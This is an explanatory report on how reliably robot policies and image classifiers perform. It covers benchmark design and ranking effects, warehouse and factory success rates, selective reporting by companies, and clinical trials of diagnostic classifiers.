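With 25 rollouts per object for each model, this test could distinguish GR00T from ACT at least 80% of the time. Counting successes within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach that rate even with 30 rollouts. By the paper's calculation, a success-or-failure test would need 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts per object to detect a difference of five points. Comparing these rollout counts somewhat overstates the new test's advantage, because two curves can be far apart at one moment even when their final success rates differ by less than five points. PhAIL's data were not enough to distinguish π0.5 from GR00T.

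Which model is better also depends on the measure, even when the gap between two curves is large. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds (51%, against 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT), while π0.5 had the highest relative speed. ACT was the most likely to beat the human operator on a randomly chosen item, but its chance was only 13.4%. It had more quick successes than the other two models but also more very slow items, so its curve crosses theirs. A factory that can hand slow items to a person might reasonably prefer ACT.

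### RoboDojo and the choice of tasks

PhAIL uses many rollouts of one kind of task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which a group of universities released in July, covers 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots of three types. Its team connected 30 policies to the benchmark through shared software. The leaderboard also has a place for a human expert, both in simulation and on real hardware.

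Developers can run their policies on the real robots remotely. To keep results comparable, the organisers fix the hardware, workspace layout, lighting and the way the scene is reset. This prevents the kind of accident that changed the ranking in PhAIL. However, each real-robot score then applies to one kind of light and one set-up, so it is little guide to how a policy performs when they change.

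The simulated half contains most of the variation in scenes. Twelve of its tasks test policies with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects, and with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table, compared with at most ten in an earlier benchmark. Developers also get 100 extra demonstrations of simple pick-and-place in varied scenes, which expose a policy to more surroundings without teaching it the test tasks. Other tasks require memory. In one, a conveyor belt carries an object out of view, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind.

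#### How GPT-6 Astra came first

In September 2026, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulation table, ahead of policies built specifically for robots. Understanding Robots reports that it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised policies showed the opposite pattern. Enough of the 42 tasks needed general knowledge to give Astra the highest average.

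A small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the ranking. Suppose a general model scores 90 on knowledge tasks and 20 on precise ones, while a specialised policy scores 40 and 60. If 19 of the 42 tasks test knowledge and the rest test precision, the general model wins by an average of 51.7 to 51.0. Replacing one knowledge task with a precise one puts the specialised policy ahead, 51.4 to 50.0. The organisers have since given systems like Astra a separate table, which avoids the misleading comparison, but the ranking within each table still depends on the mix of tasks.

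Success at one task can also be poor evidence of success at a closely related one. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for 100 metres, but the robots in that race ran into a barrier instead of stopping as a person would.

Tests in simulation also don't show how slow a model like Astra is if the simulated world waits for its next command. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes it pausing for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Researchers told Williams that this is too slow for most robot work and leaves the model unable to react to sudden changes. If an object starts to slip, a correction several seconds later comes too late.

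#### Success on the hardest real tasks

On real robots, the top general-purpose language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model use. These figures appear to include failed attempts, since Playground projects that a model succeeding nine times in ten would need about 3 minutes and $12 per task "purely by failing less". A single attempt therefore takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12.

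The best systems are improving quickly. Playground, which offers evaluations to model developers, combines several benchmarks into an index that measures the odds that one policy will outscore another. On that index, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, outscores π0 at odds of about 100 to 1. The leader's odds have doubled every five weeks since September, compared with every five months before. Scores on precise tasks, where GPT-6 Astra had been weak, rose sharply over the same three months after a year of no measurable progress.

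A policy can have high odds of outscoring a rival, however, and still fail at most tasks. One that completes 12% of the tasks in a benchmark would outscore one that completes 8% in almost every comparison. A plainer measure of success is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25% to 43% in three months. On the remaining 57% of tasks, even the best policy available fails more than one attempt in five.

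### Trials in homes

Every test so far took place at a fixed station or in a simulator. In a new home, the furniture, light, objects and layout all change at once, so a test there is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a robot is reliable. There is very little independent evidence from homes. Understanding Robots notes that almost nobody outside the leading American robot companies has tested their models, so the public mostly has videos and the companies' own reports.

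One of these companies, the humanoid robot maker Figure, says that in September 2026 its robot succeeded 56% of the time in 30 homes it had not been in before, while a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time. The difference between the versions is more useful than the 56% figure alone. Even with just one attempt per home, it would mean about 17 successes against 3, which would very rarely happen by chance. The difference fits the finding from image classifiers that more varied training data helps most in unfamiliar settings.

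The 56% is much less precise. Attempts in one home share its lighting and furniture, just as items in one PhAIL episode share a layout, so a hundred attempts in one kitchen are little evidence of how the robot would do in another. In the worst case, where all the attempts in a home succeed or fail together, 30 homes give a confidence interval from about 37% to 75%. The company also controlled which chores were included and what counted as success. The figure doesn't measure how much worse the robot did because the homes were unfamiliar, which would require its score on the same chores in homes where it had trained.

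People often measure that loss by comparing two success rates credited to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 89.4% in simulation and 12% in homes. The gap of about 77 points measures what robots lose when they leave the simulator only if the same policies attempted the same tasks in both places, and nothing in the way people quote the figures suggests that they did.

The lower figure may come from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household-chores competition run entirely in simulation, rather than from real homes. This is unconfirmed, but if so, both figures are from simulation and the contrast is between an easier test and a harder one.

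The scoring rule also matters. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists the share of chores a policy finished completely, but it ranks entries by a score that gives credit for each part of the goal achieved. A robot that puts away three of four plates gets 0.75 on the second measure and 0 on the first. The two AI Index figures aren't usable evidence of how much worse robots do in homes until someone traces both to named tests with the same tasks and scoring rule.

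## Reliability of robots and image classifiers in everyday service

A warehouse robot that makes 600 picks an hour fails six times an hour if its success rate is 99%, and once every 100 minutes if the rate is 99.9%. A trial of 70 attempts could not distinguish these two robots, but warehouse staff would notice the difference within a day. Everyday service produces enough attempts to measure such rates, but most of the records belong to the companies that build or run the systems, which choose what to publish.

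### What a failure costs

If a robot makes r attempts an hour and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{failures per hour} = r(1-p), \qquad \Pr(n \text{ steps in a row succeed}) = p^n$$

The second formula assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely.

| Success rate per attempt | Failures at 600 attempts an hour | Chance that 20 steps in a row succeed |
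|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 an hour | 1% |
| 98% | 12 an hour | 67% |
| 99% | 6 an hour | 82% |
| 99.9% | one every 100 minutes | 98% |
| 99.99% | one every 17 hours | 99.8% |

A robot that gets each step of a twenty-step chore right 98% of the time finishes the chore only two times in three. To finish nine times in ten, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

A failure matters largely because someone has to spend time clearing it. Suppose each one takes two minutes to clear. At a 99% success rate, a robot making 600 attempts an hour fails about six times and takes up 12 minutes of a person's time, so one person can look after at most five robots. At 99.9% the limit is 50, though in practice it would be lower because some failures happen at the same time.

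Warehouse robots need a success rate of 99.9% to enter service, according to Nomagic, a company that makes them (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). Its chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, says that training in simulation and on human demonstrations can bring a model to about 80% on a fairly wide range of tasks, which is almost useless in a real warehouse. Needing human help even once an hour can make a robot uneconomical. At 600 picks an hour, that is a success rate of 99.83%. Nomagic sells robots specialised for single tasks, so it has an interest in setting a high requirement, but the arithmetic supports the general point that warehouse robots must be very reliable.

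Retries can make up much of the difference. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p and a retry after a failure succeeds with probability q, the combined rate is

$$1-(1-p)(1-q)$$

If a robot's first grasp succeeds 98% of the time and a retry is just as likely to work, the robot picks up 99.96% of items within two attempts. But an item that has slipped once is probably harder to grasp than most. If only half the retries work, the overall success rate is 99%.

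One remedy is to give the retry to a different program. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes a small network that makes the first attempt and, according to the company, succeeds over 98% of the time. When it fails, a much larger VLA takes over. Nomagic also uses its VLA for the less common situations in which robots get stuck, and says this has roughly halved their calls for help. Nomagic's older, hand-written software still catches the VLA's errors, because the VLA does not reach 99.9% by itself.

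### Picking in warehouses

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a task-by-task survey of what robots could do without human control. It classed picking and placing varied items in warehouses as one of the few handling tasks in full commercial use. Roboticists interviewed for the survey put reliability at this task at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, though these figures are estimates rather than measured success rates.

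Amazon's Robin arms use suction cups to lift parcels from a pile on a conveyor belt. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, report a 98% success rate over more than 200 million picks. At the fleet's peak of 5 million parcels a day, a 2% failure rate would mean 100,000 failed picks daily, though a robot could retry many of them.

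The same paper describes a controlled comparison with over a million picks for each method. Choosing the next parcel with a model trained on past picks raised success from 92.28% to 93.73%, which cut failures by about a fifth. The researchers traced a sizeable share of the model's mistakes to hardware faults such as a bad suction cup. Training on varied images would not prevent these faults, and a laboratory trial with a new gripper would seldom reveal them.

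#### Putting items on crowded shelves

Amazon's Vulcan robots have a harder job than Robin. They work with tall fabric shelving units whose compartments are full of unrelated products, held in by elastic bands. One version puts items in and another takes them out.

In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by a robot to store items, with human observers checking every outcome. The robot stored the item correctly in 85.86% of attempts. In another 9.31% it failed but kept hold of the item, so it lost only time. The other 4.83% were defects, mostly items that fell to the floor, and 0.24% of all attempts damaged something.

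The robots stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that pace, a defect rate of 4.83% means someone has to fix a problem about every five minutes. Comparing speeds alone therefore overstates how close the robots were to replacing people.

Success also depended heavily on how much room there was. The robot succeeded 90.72% of the time when it only had to insert or stack an item in free space, but 66.67% of the time when it first had to sweep other items aside. Thin and soft products caused trouble because they pass on little force, so the robot's sensors may not detect a problem. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and slid out.

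#### Taking the right item out

The picking version works from customers' orders. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues report on a station that ran about six hours each weekday in one warehouse. The table covers the orders assigned to that station from January to March 2025.

| Stage | Orders | Share of assigned orders |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to take the item out | 5,157 | 78.6% |
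| Robot delivered the right item without a defect | 4,690 | 71.5% |

Amazon's headline figure of 90.9% is the share of attempts that succeeded, but the robot completed only 71.5% of the orders it received, as BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* points out. Both figures are correct. An engineer checking whether a chosen movement works needs the success rate per attempt, while a manager deciding how many people to keep at the manual stations needs the share of orders completed.

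The robot's 71.5% completion rate leaves out the hardest orders. Before assigning anything to the robot, Amazon's software examines a photograph of the compartment and rejects items that the robot could not identify, reach or grip with suction. This filter cut the share of orders for which the robot found no workable plan from more than 60% to below 20%. Park and colleagues describe the system as able to handle up to 80% of customers' requests. If the filter let through 80% and the robot completed 71.5% of those, the robot would complete about 57% of all orders.

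Refusing a doubtful pick is sensible because a failed attempt can drag a neighbouring product out of the compartment, as happened in about a quarter of the failures. But after a refusal, the whole shelving unit has to travel to a manual station, which adds traffic to the warehouse floor.

At that stage, regrasping helped more than any change to the plan beforehand could have. A camera on the arm tracks the item during the pick, and if the item shifts or the suction fails, the software plans a new movement. Without this correction, 4,447 of the 5,157 attempts (86%) would have succeeded. The correction saved about a third of the remaining 710. People also adjust when an object starts to slip, although they rely more on touch.

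These figures are hard to reconcile with an estimate of over 99%, especially since Vulcan is one of Epoch AI's two examples of working warehouse robots. The roboticists may have been thinking of easier picking tasks, or may have counted an item as a success if a retry worked. Vulcan may also have improved since early 2025. Vulcan is still a small part of Amazon's operation. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), from a Chinese business news site, reports that Amazon had over a million robots in October 2026 but only a few thousand arms that pick up products or parcels. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

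### A factory robot at 98%

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, has tested a humanoid robot that loads nuts at an assembly station in its car factory. In March 2026 the robot succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours and kept up with the line's 76-second cycle, as Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported. By July the rate was 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robot had also taken on two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins, and succeeded 90% of the time at each. All these figures come from Xiaomi itself.

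Failures fell almost fivefold in four months, from 9.8% of attempts to 2%. The remaining one-point gap between the robot's 98% success rate and a person's 99% means the robot fails twice as often. Chip.pl (2026), a Polish technology site, calculates that an eight-hour shift at 76 seconds a cycle has about 379 cycles, so the robot would fail almost eight times and a person fewer than four.

The true gap may not be one point. Three hours at that pace gives only about 140 cycles, so the 95% confidence interval for the March figure runs from roughly 84% to 94%. A July run of the same length would have been too short to distinguish 98% from 99%. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that in July the company did not give the number of parts, the cycle time or the robot's level of autonomy. The human figure is also a "qualification rate", which may not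 measure the same thing as the robot's success rate.

Another manufacturer, AgiBot, claims a 99.99% success rate for its factory robots over 64,828 operations, which would mean six or seven failures. Chip.pl rightly warns against comparing this figure with Xiaomi's 98%, because the tasks, the counting method and the number of robots all differ.

### Fitting the setting to the robot

Part of a deployed robot's reliability comes from how people arrange its surroundings. Xiaomi's robot takes its nuts from an automatic feeder and places them in a fixture, so each nut arrives and leaves in much the same way. When BMW tested a humanoid robot from Figure at its South Carolina plant, it added safety barriers and partitions and improved the building's 5G coverage, according to Market Business News. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds. This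 total is good evidence of endurance but doesn't measure how often the robot's attempts succeeded.

Vulcan encounters far more variety, since a single warehouse holds over a million different products and new ones arrive constantly. Amazon keeps almost everything else constant. The shelving units are alike, the camera photographs each compartment from the same relative position, and the robot does one job. A person also checks every product before it reaches the stowing robot, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and places the rest with their shortest side vertical. One person can do this for three robots.

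This arrangement makes it hard to generalise from a service record. Suppose a robot succeeds with 99% of easy items and 50% of hard ones, and that 30% of items are hard. If it handled every item, it would succeed about 84% of the time. If staff or software keep the hard items away from it, its recorded success rate is 99%, which gives no indication of how it would do with those items. A drop from 99% in one warehouse to 84% in another may therefore come from a different mix of items, rather than worse performance on either kind.

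A robot that handles easy items well and passes the others to a person may be worth buying for a warehouse manager who wants orders filled. Its success record is misleading only when someone uses it to predict how the robot would perform without the human helper or the filter that selects easy items.

### Figures that companies leave out

Companies decide which results to release, and they have more reason to announce a new robot than its withdrawal. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website in October, presented Blue Jay as a system of several coordinated arms. A note added to the page in February 2026 says that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations. According to BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation*, Amazon had promoted Blue Jay as already able to handle about 75% of the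 types of items the company stores. A spokesperson later called Blue Jay a prototype, but the launch announcement had not mentioned this.

Amazon gives the same figure for Vulcan, 75% of item types, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Unveils Robot That Can Pick and Stow Items By Touch*. This figure doesn't measure how often the robot succeeds, since a robot may be able to pick up three quarters of all products and still drop one in ten of them. Amazon also says that robots play a part in 75% of customers' orders, but BTW Media similarly points out that this includes orders for which a robot only carried the shelves to a person, who did all the picking.

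According to Chip.pl, Xiaomi did not say how it counted attempts, how often people stepped in, how long each fault took to fix or how often the robot needed servicing. The frequency of human intervention is the most important omission because it determines the cost. One call for help an hour can decide whether a robot in this industry pays for itself. A robot could reach a 98% success rate with nobody nearby or with a technician standing beside it, so the rate is of little use to a buyer without these figures.

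Withdrawn robots also stop producing records, so a survey of robots in service covers mostly those that worked well enough to keep. Similarly, Vulcan's figures cover only the orders that passed the filter. Amazon's two Vulcan papers are unusually informative because they count refusals, harmless failures and damage separately. This detail is not evidence that Vulcan is less reliable than robots whose makers publish a single favorable number.

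### New objects and new rooms

Robots still do most other handling tasks only in the laboratory. In February 2026, Epoch AI placed furniture assembly and cooking at the earliest stage of research, and rated connecting cables inside a computer, using keys and cleaning a kitchen only slightly higher. Folding laundry was further along. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and the company's robots have folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers, though napkins and towels vary much less than a household's laundry.

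According to Epoch AI, the main obstacle is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. A factory owner can keep the surroundings fixed, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture, and they won't want to retrain a robot each time. Robots in the survey were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Epoch AI considers this less serious because a robot can work for 20 hours a day or while its owner is out.

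Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a lockbox and a door. Epoch AI noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. The simulated arms that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing had learned a similar shortcut.

The roboticist Benjie Holson devised the key task as one of a set of household challenges. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months, much sooner than Holson expected. But Understanding AI (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks. It needed 176 demonstrations, about eight hours of recordings, to learn to turn a sock inside out.

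Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a different table, lighting or sock might make a robot trained with one sock on one table fail. Each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data, so eight hours of recordings would become 80 after one step and 800 after two. This is one roboticist's rule of thumb, and data from other tasks could reduce the amount needed.

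Even a commercial robot may be unable to pick up products it hasn't been trained on. Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that takes boxes from a shelf and drops them down a chute, taking about 40 seconds per box. Whenever the warehouse stocked a new product, the manufacturer, Galbot, had to train the robot to pick it up. This is workable if the warehouse's stock changes slowly.

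Progress since February has been quick, and Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes suggest that broader training helps. For now, companies still rely on human help. The robot maker 1X plans to let owners of its home robot book a remote human expert for chores the robot can't do alone, according to Market Business News. Chores finished this way should not count towards the robot's own success rate.

### Image classifiers in clinics and hospitals

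Some of the best evidence on image classifiers in use comes from medicine, because doctors can follow patients and find out later whether the classifier was right. A well-known early failure came from Thailand. Google had developed a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness, and it had been over 90% accurate in earlier tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed how nurses used it in eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

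The classifier rejected 393 of the first 1,838 photographs, or 21%, because their quality was poor. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so the photographs were worse than those the developers had worked with. A patient whose photograph failed was supposed to see a specialist, even if the eye looked healthy to a nurse. Slow internet connections added to the delays.

The developers had made the classifier strict to avoid wrong answers, much as Amazon made Vulcan refuse doubtful picks. In both cases, accuracy on accepted inputs leaves out the work left to people. The Thai study shows that a distribution shift as ordinary as a brighter room can make an accurate classifier much less useful. It examined how the system fitted into the clinics, so it isn't evidence that the classifier mislabelled the photographs it accepted.

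A recent trial in Sweden had a far better result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images. In the other, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

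Radiologists with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. In interim results, the software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without the software, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the differences between the groups. None of the warehouse or factory records for whole robot systems has a comparison this strong.

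The two percentages need some care, because the trial could count only cancers that somebody eventually found:

$$\text{share detected} = \frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening} + \text{found between screenings}}$$

The share rises if screening finds cancers that would otherwise have appeared before the next appointment, but also if it finds slow-growing cancers that would not have appeared by then, or perhaps ever. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, a difference that could be due to chance.

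For every 100 cancers in the standard group, screening found about 74, and 26 came to light later. The published rates imply that in an equally large group with the software, screening found about 95, and 23 came to light later. Radiologists therefore found about 21 more cancers at screening with the software, but only about three fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 18 may be dangerous cancers caught years early, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish the two.

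The trial tested radiologists working with a classifier, so it doesn't establish how reliable the classifier would be alone. A radiologist can overrule a false alarm or notice something the software missed, so a small change to an image can cause a software error without changing the patient's treatment. The women all attended screening in Sweden, and a hospital with other X-ray machines or different patients would need to check the results for itself. ImageNet classifiers scored lower even on new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the originals.
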